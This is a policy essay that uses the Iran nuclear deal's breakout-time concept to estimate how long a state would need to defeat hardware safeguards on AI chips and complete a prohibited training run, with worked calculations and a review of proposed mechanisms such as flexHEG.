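# Breakout time as a measure of what breakable AI chip safeguards are worth

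## AI chip safeguards and what it means that a state can break them

A hardware safeguard is a mechanism in or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. Researchers usually call these safeguards hardware-enabled mechanisms, or HEMs. Governments could use them to enforce export controls, or to check that the parties to an agreement keep their AI systems below an agreed size. But a chip's owner can study it, open it and try to alter it. A company may not get far, but a determined state can pay for the necessary laboratories and specialists, and will probably get past the safeguard eventually.

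A safeguard that a state can break may still be worth something if breaking it takes long enough for other states to notice and act, although it would be worthless if its only purpose were to make a forbidden use of the chips impossible. If delay is what matters, a safeguard that takes two years to break is worth more than one that takes two weeks. Negotiators have reasoned this way about uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Analysts call the time needed to produce that much material breakout time.

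### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most AI chips descend from graphics processors, and people in the field still call them GPUs. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and analysts often count chips in units of its H100, a chip from 2022.

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained network into a working AI model. It uses large quantities of data and is often spread over multiple chips, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A run's size is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The European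 Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

Large training runs need many chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip would need almost 8,000 years for 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them on one site and join them with very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers at the frontier typically use more than 100,000 H100s, and that the computation in the largest runs had grown more than fourfold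 a year for a decade.

This makes chips convenient to regulate. Large clusters are hard to hide, and officials can count chips, which they cannot do with ideas or data. High-end data-centre AI chips are also rare, making up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, according to an estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite. A handful of companies design and manufacture them, so a few governments acting together could get a safeguard into nearly all new ones. Those governments could not do the same for the unguarded chips that customers already have.

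### What the safeguards do

An expiring operating licence works much like a prepaid electricity meter. A regulator or manufacturer issues a digital licence for a set amount of computation and signs it with a secret key. The chip uses the matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, to check that the licence is genuine. A meter on the chip then measures use, for example by counting clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner obtains another licence. Each licence includes a serial number, so that it cannot be used twice, and the identity of one chip, so that it cannot be shared with others. Intel already sells a service, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

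Other safeguards limit what the chips can do together. The simplest halts a chip after a set number of FLOP. Another uses the fact that training needs fast links between chips. A manufacturer could join a fixed group of chips, called a pod, at full speed and restrict all traffic leaving it. One proposal limits that traffic to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with up to 900 over an H100's links to neighbouring chips. Fixed pods are awkward because chips in large clusters fail and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also describe an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect. Chips verify one another's identity before exchanging data, and only an authorised body can raise the cap.

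Location checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a private key, and the server times the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and additional servers narrow the area. The owner can delay the reply, but a regulator can treat a slow reply as suspicious. Copying the private key onto another chip is the more serious attack, because the second chip could answer from an approved location while the first is used elsewhere.

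The most ambitious design, known as flexHEG, is general-purpose. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor through which all data and instructions must pass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a later account of the same design, calls this component the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor can check the work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the FLOP of a training run, and block whatever breaks them. The rules are software, which the parties can change only if an agreed number of them sign the update. A chip that misses its regular update, every three months in the proposal's example, stops working. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and blows microscopic fuses that permanently disable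 the chip.

All of these mechanisms depend on how well they withstand interference by the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as hardware that makes interference too expensive for some attackers but not all. They define tamper-evident hardware as hardware that does not prevent interference but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. For example, the seal on a medicine bottle is easy to break, but a broken seal shows that someone may have opened the bottle.

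### How much of this exists

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware into four grades of readiness. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear way to build them. The safeguards above received these grades:

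| Safeguard | Ansari's grade, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location check by response time, in software | Near-term |
| Location check in hardware with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D |
| Licence check using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licence check able to withstand a state | Requires R&D |
| FLOP meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Limit on cluster size, imposed from outside the chip | Near-term |
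| Networking limit in the chip itself | Speculative |
| Guarantee processor (flexHEG) | Requires R&D |

None of them reached the top grade. The measures Ansari found deployable in April were mostly older and more administrative: cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection and export controls. The grades are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret work may have gone further. Still, Ansari reports that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari adds four more years for guarded chips to spread widely, for a total of six to eight years or more.

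Location checks have advanced fastest since then. Nvidia now offers a service called Fleet Intelligence, in which a program on the customer's servers sends Nvidia data about the chips and uses cryptography to verify their integrity. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location partly from communication delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

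So one row of the table is out of date, and software location checking belongs in the top grade. This is real progress against smuggling, but it probably helps much less against a state, because the software runs on servers the operator controls and reports a chip's location without limiting what the chip does.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips within a year of enactment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November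 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill. The bill might not change the hardware much, though. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes text from the version a House committee passed in March, which counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism, so the Commerce Department could satisfy the law without any change to the chips.

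### Two standards for a safeguard against states

Petrie and colleagues want chips with their proposed safeguard, flexHEG, to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries". Rival powers have no third party that they all trust to police an agreement, so Petrie and colleagues want the hardware to do it. They also argue that some violations could do irreversible harm or leave nobody able to punish the violator, so the safeguard has to prevent them. The design would be open source so that every party could check it for hidden functions. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, as The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported. Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2024 that some version of flexHEG would work, but uncertain how much security it could achieve.

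Ansari proposes a lower bar that depends on the attacker. For companies and well-funded non-state groups, breaking the safeguard should cost more than complying with the rule. States can afford that cost, so for them Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for nuclear material in states that admit its inspectors but cannot remotely shut down those states' facilities. For the next practical step, CNAS had similarly suggested that tamper-evident chips could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

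Ansari's standard looks much more attainable than the other, but evidence of tampering does not by itself stop an attacker, and its value depends on who the attacker is. CNAS distinguishes covert attackers, who will spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, from open ones, who do not care. The prospect of discovery may be enough to deter a covert attacker. Against an open one, evidence helps only if it arrives while others can still prevent the forbidden training run from finishing. An inspector who finds broken enclosures six months after the run ends can do little about it. The IAEA's standard therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how long a safeguard takes to break, and a safeguard that is both tamper-evident and slow to break is worth more than one that is only tamper-evident.

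### Breakout time as a research question

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "compute breakout time", meaning the time an actor would need to carry out particular prohibited AI activities, among roughly 400 open research questions. Barnett and Scher wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They give no estimates of breakout time, but divide it into smaller questions: how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip of the H100's class, and how long a state would take to build covert data centres, given its present capacity and different hardware-enabled mechanisms. They think the second question matters most if countries restrain one another by threatening sabotage, because such threats work only if each side can see what the other is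 building.

Their definition is broader than the one nuclear analysts use, because it includes secret chip production and hidden data centres, whose nuclear equivalents are called sneak-out. In the narrower sense, breakout time runs from a state's decision to break a limit to its completion of a prohibited training run, meaning one that an agreement or rule forbids, usually because it exceeds a FLOP limit. Defeating the safeguard takes up only part of that time, because the state must also carry out the run. If the state has enough unguarded chips for the run, the safeguard adds nothing to breakout time, however long it would take to defeat.

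## How breakout time was calculated and used in the Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear breakout time is the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. It excludes the remaining work of turning the material into metal, shaping a core, building the explosives that compress the core, and making the device small enough for a missile. Estimates of Iran's breakout time are about uranium because Iran had no plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

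### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to less than 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. Iran enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next.

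Analysts usually measure the material needed for one bomb by the IAEA's "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide written for the 2015 debate in Congress. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, and it allows for losses in manufacture. A bomb can be made with less, but many people take the figure for the minimum, a mistake that Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, set out to correct. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms where the IAEA uses 8. The IAEA's figure is also partly political, since a lower one would, according to Moore, oblige the agency to inspect more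 often, which would cost its member states money.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, gives the standard formula:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so the feed must equal the product plus the waste, and the same holds for the uranium-235 alone. The three fractions and the amount of product therefore determine the amounts of feed and waste and the separative work. In Bernstein's example, it takes 211 kilograms of natural uranium and 231 SWU to produce one kilogram of uranium enriched to 95 per cent, with 0.25 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste.

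The formula gives between 4,700 and 5,400 SWU for a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, if the waste still contains 0.3 to 0.4 per cent uranium-235. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 SWU in a March 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute, *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

### The calculation

Breakout time is then a division, much like the sum for the length of a training run in section 1:

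Breakout time in years = SWU needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU each produces in a year)

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, had been producing 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, according to Heinonen's fact sheet. This figure is based on measurements. IAEA reports covered the machine's output for more than a decade, and the United States reportedly ran IR-1s to test its assumptions, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) recounts. In early 2015 Iran had about 9,000 IR-1s running. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have taken about 6.7 months to produce 5,000 SWU. Switching on another 9,000 that stood idle would have halved the time.

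The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action or JCPOA, limited Iran's number of centrifuges, its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment. Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, and the deal let it keep 6,104 IR-1s, of which only 5,060 could enrich uranium for the first ten years. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 machines need just under 12 months to do 5,000 SWU. Iran also had to remove about 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges. Heinonen rated these at 5 SWU a year each, so together they could do as much work as 5,000 IR-1s.

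All of this assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. If it already has enriched uranium, part of the work is done. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) called such a stock "stored enrichment work", a phrase from Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort because they remove most of the unwanted uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent has 26, at 20 per cent four, and at 60 per cent fewer than one.

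The table applies the formula to four starting materials. It assumes that Iran has enough of each material for a bomb and runs the 5,060 centrifuges at 1 SWU a year each. The figures are rounded.

| Starting material | Work left for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,000 SWU | 12 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 1,800 SWU | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 500 SWU | 5 weeks |
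| Enriched to 60% | 125 SWU | 9 days |

The deal limited Iran's uranium stock and enrichment level as well as its centrifuges, because all three affect breakout time. For 15 years Iran could not enrich beyond 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level. A bomb takes roughly 1,000 kilograms of it, and Iran had more than 7,000 when the deal was signed. Heinonen estimated that with a stock that large, the 9,000 running centrifuges would have needed three months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, instead of six or seven.

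The permitted 300 kilograms contained roughly 900 SWU of enrichment work, which would save 5,060 centrifuges about two months. The simple calculation therefore gives ten months under the deal, not twelve. If each machine produced only 0.75 SWU a year, it gives 13 months. According to the Belfer Center, US officials arrived at a year by using the IR-1's observed performance and the existing layout of the cascades, which did not suit the production of weapons-grade uranium. A year looks like a fair central estimate on these inputs, but officials often presented it as a guaranteed minimum, and it was slightly too long for that.

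Critics thought the official one-year estimate was much too long. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in the *New York Times* that Iran would hardly limit itself to 5,060 centrifuges in a breakout when it had about 14,000 more in storage. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author had helped to write the US government's factsheet on the 2013 interim agreement, replied that centrifuges take a long time to install and balance, and break if engineers hurry. In its fastest two years Iran had installed about 11,000. Inspectors would also notice thousands of machines leaving storage. The stored centrifuges would therefore not all count from the first day, but some would surely have been running before the year was out. The Belfer Center's guide reports that some outside experts took "a few months or more" off the official figure for reasons like these.

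### Why the negotiators wanted a year

The Arms Control Association put Iran's breakout time before the interim agreement of November 2013 at two to three months, and the Belfer Center put it at one to two months. Iran then had almost enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent for a bomb. Under the agreement, it stopped making more and diluted or converted what it had.

Supporters of the 2015 deal described the one-year breakout time as a buffer that would give other countries time to respond. A State Department official later called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" US negotiating goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The number was also convenient because it was unclassified, Congress could follow it, and negotiators could see at once how much a concession on centrifuges would shorten it. These reasons don't explain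 why the goal was twelve months instead of nine or eighteen.

Heinonen's fact sheet comes closer to an explanation. He argued that breakout time has to be long enough to detect a violation and act on it. If Iran did not try to hide the violation, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did try to hide it, the IAEA would have to rely on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round would take about another month. In 2013, a well-concealed breakout could have been over before the laboratories finished. A year would leave several months for a response, although Heinonen warned that disputes over the evidence could use up much of that time.

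The Belfer Center's guide lists the intended responses as tougher sanctions and, if necessary, military action. The deal included a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions automatically, and supporters expected detection to make it easier to win international backing for either response.

US intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for the work on a weapon other than enrichment, and that it could do this work while it enriched the uranium. On those assumptions, the deal did not lengthen the total time to a weapon, because the other work would have taken a year whether enrichment took two months or twelve. But weapon design needs few people and little equipment, so intelligence agencies have trouble detecting it, and Iran might have done most of it in secret beforehand. Enrichment at declared sites takes thousands of machines, which inspectors visit.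 The deal slowed enrichment and so lengthened visible breakout time, the part that follows the first act others could detect.

The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. Iran could begin replacing its IR-1 centrifuges with better ones after year 10, and the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level were to end after year 15. President Obama said in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* traced his remark to particular provisions of the deal. Some Belfer Center contributors expected a breakout time of two to three months at year 15, while others expected a few weeks.

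### From a year to a week

Breakout time fell much sooner, because the United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still estimated its breakout time at about twelve months. Different organizations made the later estimates using different assumptions, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Reported by |
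|---|---|---|
| Before November 2013 | 1–3 months | Belfer Center, Arms Control Association |
| Mid-2015 | 2–3 months | Belfer Center |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Arms Control Association |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Congressional Research Service |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | Congressional Research Service |

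Iran exceeded the limits one after another and notified the IAEA as it did so. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 2 and 4.5 per cent, enough for a bomb after further enrichment, and was running several hundred advanced centrifuges alongside the IR-1s. It ended the deal's additional monitoring in February 2021 and later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Enriching to that level explains most of the fall in breakout time to one week, since only about a fortieth of the enrichment work then remains. Better centrifuges account for the rest. The IR-2m and the similar IR-4 each produce an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

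Some of the lost breakout time could not be recovered. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, State Department officials said that even full compliance would no longer restore a one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to operate advanced centrifuges. Its engineers would keep that knowledge even if Iran diluted its uranium and dismantled the centrifuges. JINSA (2022), a Washington advocacy group critical of the deal, estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months if Iran could store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them.

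### What a week's breakout time led to

From March 2022 to June 2025, Iran was about a week away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, but it did not rush to build one. A public US intelligence assessment in 2025 found that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, has said that in June 2025 the agency had no information indicating a structured programme to build one. US intelligence agencies had become somewhat less confident, however. In early 2024 they stated that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, but they left that statement out of later assessments.

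Iran seems to have used the short breakout time mainly for bargaining. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran's steps were gradual, open and reversible, as one would expect of a government seeking sanctions relief. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes Iran's "nuclear latency", its underlying capacity to build nuclear weapons, as high, but this capacity did not protect the country from attack.

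Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nobody had announced detecting a breakout. The short breakout time cannot fully explain the attack, as Iran and Israel had already exchanged direct strikes in October 2024. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* also suggests, from leaks and public statements, that Israel and the United States interpreted the intelligence differently because their doctrines and tolerance for risk differ. Still, a week is too short to detect a breakout and then respond, so governments that want to stop a bomb by force have to decide before there is any violation to detect. This probably made an attack more likely.

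The attack set Iran back less than the damage might suggest. US agencies estimated before the war that Iran would need nine months to build a weapon, and afterwards that it would need a year (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026, *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*). These estimates cover building the whole weapon, so they are not comparable with the one-week breakout time. A second US-Israeli campaign, which began in February 2026 and mainly targeted conventional forces, did not change the estimate.

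The fighting also ended most outside monitoring of the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the June 2025 strikes, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. The deal ended in October 2025. In a memorandum with the United States in June 2026, Iran reaffirmed that it would not procure or develop nuclear weapons, and officials on both sides have said it has not resumed enrichment. The IAEA believes the enriched uranium is still in the country, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was under rubble and that there was no plan to recover it.

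Outsiders can therefore no longer calculate Iran's breakout time. They have a good idea of how much uranium Iran has to work with, if it can reach it, but do not know how many centrifuges still work. They also know very little about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let the IAEA inspect. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Monitoring and the threat of force were supposed to support each other, but Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

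### Criticisms of the measure

The Isfahan plant illustrates the most serious objection, which is that the one-year estimate did not account for sneak-out. The estimate covered only declared facilities, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the US government thought Iran was more likely to use covert ones. Iran had built both of its main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, in secret. According to Heinonen, Iran could build an entirely separate chain of secret facilities, or make low-enriched uranium openly and finish enriching it at a small hidden site. He also listed programmes that foreign intelligence had missed for a time, including the Soviet centrifuge programme, a Syrian reactor and an advanced centrifuge plant in North Korea.

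Defenders of the deal replied that it made hidden plants easier to find. It gave the IAEA the right to monitor centrifuge production and uranium supplies, so Iran would have needed secret sources of both to supply a hidden plant. The Brookings commentary opposed destroying the stored IR-1s because Iran would then have demanded a factory for spare machines, which could hide an illegitimate one. David Albright, a physicist who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, was less sure that inspectors would find hidden plants. The deal allowed up to 24 days before inspectors could enter a suspect site. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) judged that Iran could clear away a plant with tens or perhaps a few hundred advanced centrifuges in that time, but not one with thousands.

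How much a small plant matters depends on the stock of enriched uranium it can start from. Iran once ran test cascades of 164 IR-2m centrifuges. At 3 to 5 SWU a year per centrifuge, one such cascade would need six to ten years to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material from natural uranium, but only two to three months from 60 per cent uranium. The defenders' reply was therefore reasonable in 2015, when the deal kept the stock small and inspectors had wide access, but neither condition holds now.

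Another criticism is that breakout estimates often assume the worst case, in which few machines break and the engineers make no mistakes. In 2015 Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium, and the Belfer Center's guide argued that it could not be sure of its own breakout time. The Brookings commentary and the Arms Control Association both doubt that a government would risk war for a single untested device, and building several would take longer and be easier to detect. But some simplifications understate the danger, since a skilled designer may need less than the assumed 25 kilograms. The argument about needing several bombs also became much weaker as Iran's uranium stock grew. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons within about a week.

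Pessimistic assumptions make sense for deciding how early to prepare a response, but are more dangerous as grounds for launching one. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that a focus on breakout encourages the belief that a country must be stopped before it has material for one bomb, which can be used to justify a military strike. It added that a strike might persuade Iran to build a weapon.

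The Association's main criticism is that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Iran's breakout time fell by more than half between 2019 and 2020 without any sign that its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the next five years are even stronger evidence for this criticism. The usual reply is that negotiators can count centrifuges but cannot inspect intentions, which may change within a week. That justifies limiting capacity, but not treating a short breakout time as a forecast that Iran will build a bomb, so the Association wanted the limits combined with diplomacy that would give Iran less reason to want one.

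Finally, governments may have time and fail to use it. Albright reminded the Senate that ten years after signing a 1994 nuclear agreement with the United States, North Korea had renounced it and was building weapons, and Washington was in a poor position to stop it. Iran's breakout time took almost three years to fall from a year to a week. Heinonen had warned in 2015 of such a "creep-out", in which a country exceeds its limits gradually. The Arms Control Association would reply that Iran was responding to the US withdrawal and offering to reverse its steps, so the failure was in diplomacy rather than in the measure. That is probably right about the cause. But the one-year buffer was designed for a sudden dash, and Iran moved in small steps, none large enough by itself to trigger the response that the year was meant to allow.

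## The stages of an AI breakout and how long each takes

To carry out a prohibited training run on guarded chips, a state has to find a way past the safeguard, apply it to enough chips, and then train the model. Preparation, conversion and the run are convenient names for these stages. Research on chip safeguards has no standard way of dividing up a breakout, so this division is a new synthesis and not an established model. It allows a calculation like the one for Iran:

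Breakout time = preparation + conversion + run − any overlap between them

Preparation is mostly laboratory work. Specialists take sample chips apart, look for weaknesses and test attacks until one works reliably. Other teams can write the training software and collect the data in the meantime.

How long conversion takes depends on the kind of attack. A fleet-wide defeat, once found, works on all chips of a type with little extra work. For example, a state that stole the secret key used to sign operating licences could license every chip it owned, so conversion would take almost no time. A chip-by-chip defeat needs physical work on each chip, such as opening a sealed enclosure without setting off its sensors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that some violations would need only a few compromised chips, but large-scale violations would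 need many.

The run is the easiest stage to calculate:

Length of run = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Developers already use this relation in reverse, calculating a run's size from its duration, to report their runs under the EU's AI Act. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes a small training stage in which 16 Nvidia B200 chips ran for 10,674 seconds. At a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 30 per cent utilisation, the stage used 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

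### When the clock starts

Breakout time starts with a decision that other governments usually cannot observe. They can respond only to what they detect, so visible breakout time matters more to them. Preparation for an AI breakout, like weapon design in Iran's case, is easy to hide. It needs a laboratory, some specialists and a small number of chips, which a state can buy openly or set aside from its own stock. Conversion and the run are much harder to hide because they involve whole data centres.

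Suppose a state needs two years in the laboratory to defeat a safeguard, then 54 days to convert its chips and finish the run. Its breakout time is more than two years, but its visible breakout time may be only 54 days, leaving other governments just weeks to act. A safeguard that took four years to defeat would nearly double the breakout time without lengthening the visible part.

The state may finish its preparation before it decides whether to use it. Governments fund codebreaking before deciding which messages to read, and one could similarly fund research on defeating chip safeguards as a precaution. If its leaders later chose to break the agreement, breakout time would include only conversion and the run. Other governments could not easily tell whether the preparation was complete, so they would be wise to assume it was.

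Slow preparation is still useful because it delays the earliest possible breakout, and a state may have to repeat it when the hardware changes. If manufacturers introduced a substantially different safeguard every two years and each took three years to defeat, the state would never have a working attack on the newest chips. But it would have one on its older chips, and it might own many of them.

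When visible breakout time starts also depends on what others monitor. With a chip-by-chip defeat, the first detectable act is probably taking large numbers of chips out of service. With a fleet-wide defeat, there may be nothing to detect until the run begins, and little even then if the chips keep sending normal reports.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has 100,000 guarded H100-class chips. Each has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training, and runs at 40 per cent of that peak.

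- One chip does 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.
- All 100,000 do 3.96 × 10^19 per second.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so together they do about 3.42 × 10^24 FLOP per day.

A fleet-wide defeat of the safeguards lets every chip start at once. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 0.29 days, or about 7 hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 292 days.

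Now suppose the state has to convert its chips one by one and manages 2,000 a day, as 1,000 technicians would if each chip took half a working day. The last of the 100,000 chips is ready after 50 days. If each chip joins the run as soon as it is converted, an average of 50,000 chips are working during those 50 days. Together they complete 2.5 million chip-days, where one chip-day is the work one chip does in a day. The run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.92 million chip-days, so the full 100,000 chips finish the remaining 0.42 million in about four days, for a total of 54 days. The run of 10^27 FLOP needs 29.2 million, which leaves 26.7 million after conversion. That takes another 267 days, for a total of 317.

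The smallest run finishes long before conversion is complete. It needs only 29,200 chip-days, which the state reaches on the sixth day, with fewer than 11,000 chips converted.

| Size of run | Fleet-wide defeat | 2,000 chips a day, each starting at once | 2,000 chips a day, none added after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 5 days | 8 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 54 days | 76 days |
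| 10^27 FLOP | 292 days | 317 days | 342 days |

Conversion takes 50 days but adds only about 25 to each of the two longer runs. The first chips start immediately and the last wait 50 days, so the average chip loses 25 days of work, which the complete cluster needs 25 more days to make up. This delay is the same for both runs, but it nearly doubles the length of the 10^26 run and adds less than a tenth to the 10^27 run.

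The last column is for a training run that cannot add chips once it has begun, so the state has to choose when to stop converting chips and start training. For 10^26 FLOP, it does best to start after 38 days with about 76,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, believes that developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort, so the true figure probably lies between the last two columns.

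### How far to trust the example

The calculation uses the chip's rated maximum speed and a cautious estimate of utilisation, 40 per cent. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 40 to 70 per cent for the largest training runs. At 70 per cent, the 10^27 run would take 167 days instead of 292. The state could also train at 8-bit precision, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. With 8-bit training and 50 per cent utilisation, every run in the fleet-wide column would take two-fifths as long, and the longest would take 117 days.

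The rate of 2,000 chips a day is an assumption, because the safeguard does not exist yet and nobody has published a measured rate. A tenfold error would change how long a run takes by much less than tenfold, because the state can start training with whatever chips it has. At 200 chips a day, the 10^26 run would take 171 days, about three times as long as before, and the 10^27 run would take 542 days.

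For a long training run, a safeguard that disables chips could be worth far more than one that only slows their conversion. If half of all conversion attempts set off a self-disabling mechanism like flexHEG's, the state would end up with 50,000 working chips, and the 10^27 run would take about 610 days instead of 317.

The number of chips is the other large uncertainty, and 100,000 is low for a leading AI power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 each of five leading American developers was using the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could now complete about 70 runs of that size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's original training took.

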